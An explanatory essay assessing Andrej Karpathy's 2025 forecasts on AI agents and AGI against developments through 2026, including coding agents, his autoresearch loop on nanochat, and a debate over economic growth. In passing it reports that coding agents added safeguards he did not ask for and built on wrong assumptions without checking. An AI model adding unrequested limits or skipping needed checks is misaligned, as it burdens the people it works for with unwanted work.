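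His forecasts about programming did better. In 2017 he described neural networks as "Software 2.0", a kind of software in which people choose the data and training finds the program. In a June 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he recalled that as Tesla's Autopilot improved, its neural networks grew and his team deleted much of the hand-written code. In 2023 he said that English had become a programming language, because people could instruct an LLM in plain English. Neither forecast had a date, but both describe the way many programmers work in 2026.

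He was more cautious about agents. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI Co-founder* (2023) quotes him telling a group of developers that agents were a "crazy future" that might still be "a bit far off". In the June 2025 talk he compared a model to a colleague with amnesia, who starts each day from nothing and so never builds up knowledge of the organisation. According to the newsletter Latent Space's summary, he recommended products with only partial autonomy because of the gap between demo and product that he knew from self-driving cars. When others called 2025 "the year of agents", he answered that this would be the decade of agents.

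### Where the ten years came from

In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy held agents to his strict standard. He asked why Patel did not already give his employees' work to Claude or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and answered that "they just don't work". He said they were not intelligent or multimodal enough, could not use a computer properly and had no continual learning, so they did not retain what they learned on the job. He thought fixing these problems would take about a decade.

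Patel asked Karpathy why he chose a decade and not one year or fifty. Karpathy said it was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail, and he gave no calculation that could be checked. The problems seemed solvable but difficult, he said, and "it just feels like a decade to me".

It also makes his forecast for agents hard to separate from his forecast for AGI, since a system that employers could hire for any job would nearly meet his definition of AGI. He noted that most people now leave physical work out of that definition, and guessed that the remaining knowledge work, which people could do from home, made up 10 to 20% of the economy. In a follow-up post covered by Fortune (2025), he called ten years "a very bullish timeline for AGI", although his timeline was five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions.

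His caution came partly from writing nanochat, which he had just published. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code cover every step of building a small version of ChatGPT and took him a little over a month to write. Agents were good at routine code and helped him with Rust, a language he was still learning, but he found them "not net useful" on the core of the project. They kept trying to replace his own routine for combining results from eight processors with the standard tool, added safeguards he did not need, and used outdated commands.

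Patel pointed out that many people expect AI to speed up its own development, and that agents now seemed worst at this work. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were "a bit longer". Agents were not very good at writing code that nobody had written before, and AI research needs such code.

### Two months later

In November 2025 Karpathy still wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents. In December the proportions were reversed, according to his January post on X, which The Decoder summarises in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called this the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades of programming.

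By February he was more emphatic, writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (post collected by the programmer Simon Willison in *43 posts tagged "andrej-karpathy"*). He gave the example of a dashboard for analysing video, which an agent built in 30 minutes from his plain-English description (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*). The job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. In March, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reported that he had stopped writing code himself.

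In his October interview, Karpathy said that he used Claude and Codex daily, found them "extremely impressive" and considered them a "miraculous technology". He said "They just don't work" to explain why nobody could hire an agent as an employee. The Decoder's January headline was therefore wrong to describe him as "calling AI agents useless". He did change his mind about how useful agents were for serious programming, but his own later summary, that they basically did not work before December, also makes the change look more clear-cut than it was.

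In January Karpathy still complained about many of the faults he had described in October, including bloated code and misunderstandings. He said agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. But correcting an agent's work now took him less effort than doing the work himself.

### Agents on his own training code

In March 2026 Karpathy tried agents on the kind of work that had made him pessimistic. His program *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) gives an agent a simplified version of nanochat and tells it to improve the training. The agent edits one file, trains a small model for exactly five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards it and tries something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The person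 writes only a page of instructions in English.

Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reports that early runs kept 15 of 83 changes (18%) and 29 of 276 (11%). The two-day run of 700 experiments found 20 improvements (3%). The runs differed in size and may not have counted improvements in the same way, but one would expect the success rate to fall as the easy gains run out.

Progress on the full nanochat gives a better idea of what the agents added. In *nanochat*, Karpathy (2025) keeps a table of how long it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The time fell from 3.04 hours in late January to 2.02 hours on 4 March. Two rounds of changes found by agents then cut it by 18%, to 1.65 hours, according to the software company Apidog. The largest single gain in the table, 27%, came just before that, when Karpathy and another contributor switched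 to a different training dataset. An agent in the published version of autoresearch could not have made that change, because it is not allowed to edit the file that prepares the data.

Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that companies had used for years to automate such searches. He replied that the older methods were far weaker. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) explains that they mostly depend on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while an LLM can read research papers and form a hypothesis about what to try. It also points out that the agent was improving a different, much smaller model, not itself.

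Still, the result undermines the argument from nanochat. Within five months, agents had gone from being no net help on this code to finding improvements that Karpathy had missed. The tasks differed, because in October he wanted clean code that fitted his unusual design and in March he wanted a better score. But improving the score is much more relevant to the speed of AI research.

Karpathy then predicted that "all LLM frontier labs will do this". He expected swarms of agents to test ideas on small models and promote the best ones to larger models, with people "optionally" contributing at the edges. He called the remaining problems "just engineering". Two months later he joined Anthropic to work on this. In October he had told Patel that he did not think he would uniquely improve a frontier lab and had chosen to work on education instead.

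Kahn reports that in an early trial, Tobias Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, let autoresearch work overnight on an AI model that used internal company data. It ran 37 experiments, and Lütke said performance improved by 19%. The method was therefore not limited to nanochat, but the trial only weakly supports Karpathy's forecast about frontier labs, whose training code is far larger.

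Karpathy does not seem to have replaced his ten-year forecast with another number. None of his posts that Willison collected between the interview and June 2026 contains one. He has had a commercial interest in the subject since May, so his praise in June for Claude Fable 5, his employer's model, is weaker evidence than his change of mind in the winter, when he was independent.

### Why cars were a poor guide to coding

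Patel had objected in October that software should spread faster than self-driving cars. Engineers working on those cars spent much of the decade teaching them to perceive their surroundings and handle unfamiliar situations, whereas language models now have some common sense that applies to every new task. Running another copy of a model is also much cheaper than building another car.

Karpathy mostly agreed with the point about cost and said "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. He was less sure how much common sense came automatically, since models still had many gaps. He also expected law, insurance and public attitudes to cause delays, as with self-driving cars. He thought mistakes in software could be even worse than mistakes on the road, because a single security hole can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

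For coding, Patel's objection has held up better. The most important difference from driving may be that code is easier to check. A programmer can usually find a coding agent's mistakes by reading the changes or running tests, and can then reject them, whereas it is often too late to step in when a driverless car makes a mistake. An agent that is right 90% of the time can therefore save a lot of work, while a car that completes 90% of its rides safely still needs a driver. Karpathy had made much the same point in June 2025, when he praised coding tools for showing each change in red and green so that people could review it quickly, so he had a reason to expect useful agents long before reliable ones.

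Karpathy's march of nines is compatible with a sudden change in usefulness. Suppose that a task takes 100 steps and that any mistake ruins it. Then

chance of finishing the task = (chance of getting one step right)¹⁰⁰

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 37% of 100-step tasks if any mistake meant failure. At 99.9%, it would finish 90%. This is only an illustration, because real agents can correct some of their mistakes and one mistake often leads to another. But it shows how steady progress could feel like the "threshold of coherence" that Karpathy believed agents had crossed in December.

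The comparison with cars works better for an agent in Karpathy's strict sense. People hire an employee partly so that they do not have to check everything, and an agent in that role would need the later nines of reliability.

### The missing abilities in late 2026

Of the four things Karpathy said agents lacked, intelligence has improved most clearly. Tan reports that in early 2026 Claude took an hour to solve a graph theory problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for weeks. By the end of the year, models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

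Agents' judgement was still weak early in the year. In January Karpathy complained that they did not ask for clarification, point out inconsistencies or object when they should have, as a good employee would. In February, The Decoder reports, he wrote that agents still needed people for direction, judgement and taste. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him saying that he was "becoming a bottleneck", because he still had to decide what was worth building and how to direct his agents. By these accounts agents could do much of a programmer's work but could not yet take over the job. These complaints are about coding, though, and newer models may do better.

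Karpathy has a good explanation for this uneven progress. In November 2025, a month after the interview, he wrote that AI would do best at tasks it can practise, meaning tasks it can restart, attempt many times efficiently and have scored automatically. Code often meets these conditions because a program can run tests on it, but no such test can check whether a report addresses the right question. Lütke, for example, also used the autoresearch method on software that Shopify's shops rely on. Willison notes that 974 existing tests protected it from mistakes, and after about 120 experiments it ran 53% faster. Karpathy's prediction about practice has held up much better than his ten-year forecast.

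Computer use has also improved a lot since Karpathy attempted it in 2016. In February 2026 he was enthusiastic about "claws", agents that run on a person's own computer, take instructions by message and schedule their own tasks, although he was wary of running OpenClaw, the best-known one. Companies now sell agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases, so it is no longer true that agents "can't do computer use", though they may not do it reliably. Wiblin (2026) describes experiments in which AI managers ran a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In July he still counted complex real-world tasks among the models' main weaknesses, and he considers the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

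Multimodality is harder to score. Karpathy's example in the interview was slides, which are more difficult for agents than code because the layout is visual and no standard tool shows what an agent has changed. In April 2026 he observed that OpenAI's free voice mode still failed at very simple questions while its best coding agent could reorganise a whole code base. Willison adds that the voice mode ran on a much older model, so the contrast partly reflects what OpenAI chose to improve rather than what was possible.

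Karpathy's doubts about continual learning have held up best, though this depends on what counts as learning. He thinks that people turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge during sleep, and he wanted something similar for models, with changes to at least some of the weights. The agents of 2026 mostly work around the problem by keeping notes. Autoresearch saves a history of successful changes, and Lütke's version records the state of its experiments in a file for the agent to read later. Such notes partly address Karpathy's complaint that "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it", but they are not learning in his stronger sense because the model's weights do not change.

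Karpathy's forecast of a decade was much too pessimistic for coding, but it is still open for agents that companies could hire like employees. If companies could hire such agents in 2027, the forecast would have been too pessimistic by about eight years. Nobody can show that it was too optimistic until about 2035.

### How others saw it

Some observers thought at the time that Karpathy's timeline was too long. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that a decade was far too long for agents, though less so for full AGI. He looks right on both points so far.

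The day before he heard the interview, Willison had accepted that 2025 was the year of agents. He soon saw that he and Karpathy meant different things by "agents". Willison meant models that use tools in a loop, and he thought good coding agents had already arrived. He agreed that agents able to replace people and learn continually would not appear in 2025. Karpathy later said that coding agents started to work that December, so by his account the slogan he had objected to, "the year of agents", was correct for coding.

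Geoffrey Hinton, whose team built AlexNet, made the opposite mistake when he predicted that AI would replace radiologists. He was too quick to conclude that AI could do the whole job from its skill at reading images. Karpathy told Patel that the profession was still growing, even though computer vision had become very good at reading the images, because the job also involves working with patients and much else. But because Karpathy judged agents by whether they could do a whole job, he underestimated how soon they would take over a large part of his own work.

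### Growth and other long-range forecasts

Karpathy made several forecasts in the interview that nobody can score yet. He expects that AI in ten years will still consist of giant neural networks trained by gradient descent. He thinks that in 20 years a model with only a billion weights could hold a very productive conversation if it looked up facts instead of memorising them. Patel thought even smaller models might be enough. Karpathy also expects AI to handle about 80% of call-centre work at first, while people do the rest and each supervise several AIs.

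Karpathy's boldest long-range forecast is that AGI will not change the rate of economic growth. He had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in GDP, the total output of an economy, and could not find them. He argued that new technologies spread so gradually that their effects blend into the same growth of about 2% a year. He expects the same of AI, even if it helps build its successors, because engineers have always used their tools to make better tools.

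Patel disagreed, arguing that true AGI would supply labour itself, as if billions of skilled people had joined the economy. He pointed out that growth had risen about tenfold once before, from 0.2% to 2% in the Industrial Revolution, and that places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by more than 10% a year for decades. He thought 20% annual growth was possible. Karpathy doubted the older growth figures and saw no precedent for a sudden jump, but said he was "pretty willing to be convinced".

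The difference is enormous. At 2% growth an economy doubles in 35 years, and at 20% it doubles in less than four. Karpathy's guess about the size of knowledge work gives some idea of what Patel's figure would require. If knowledge work is 20% of the economy and everything else keeps growing at 2%, total growth of 20% means

0.2 × growth of knowledge work + 0.8 × 2% = 20%

so the output of knowledge work would have to grow by 92% a year. This favours Karpathy, at least at the start. But it assumes that better knowledge work does nothing for the other 80%, and Patel's argument is that it would, through new inventions, new companies and eventually robots.

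Ordinary growth in 2026 would not settle the argument, because both men were talking about the world after AGI. Both would expect growth of about 2% until AGI arrives.
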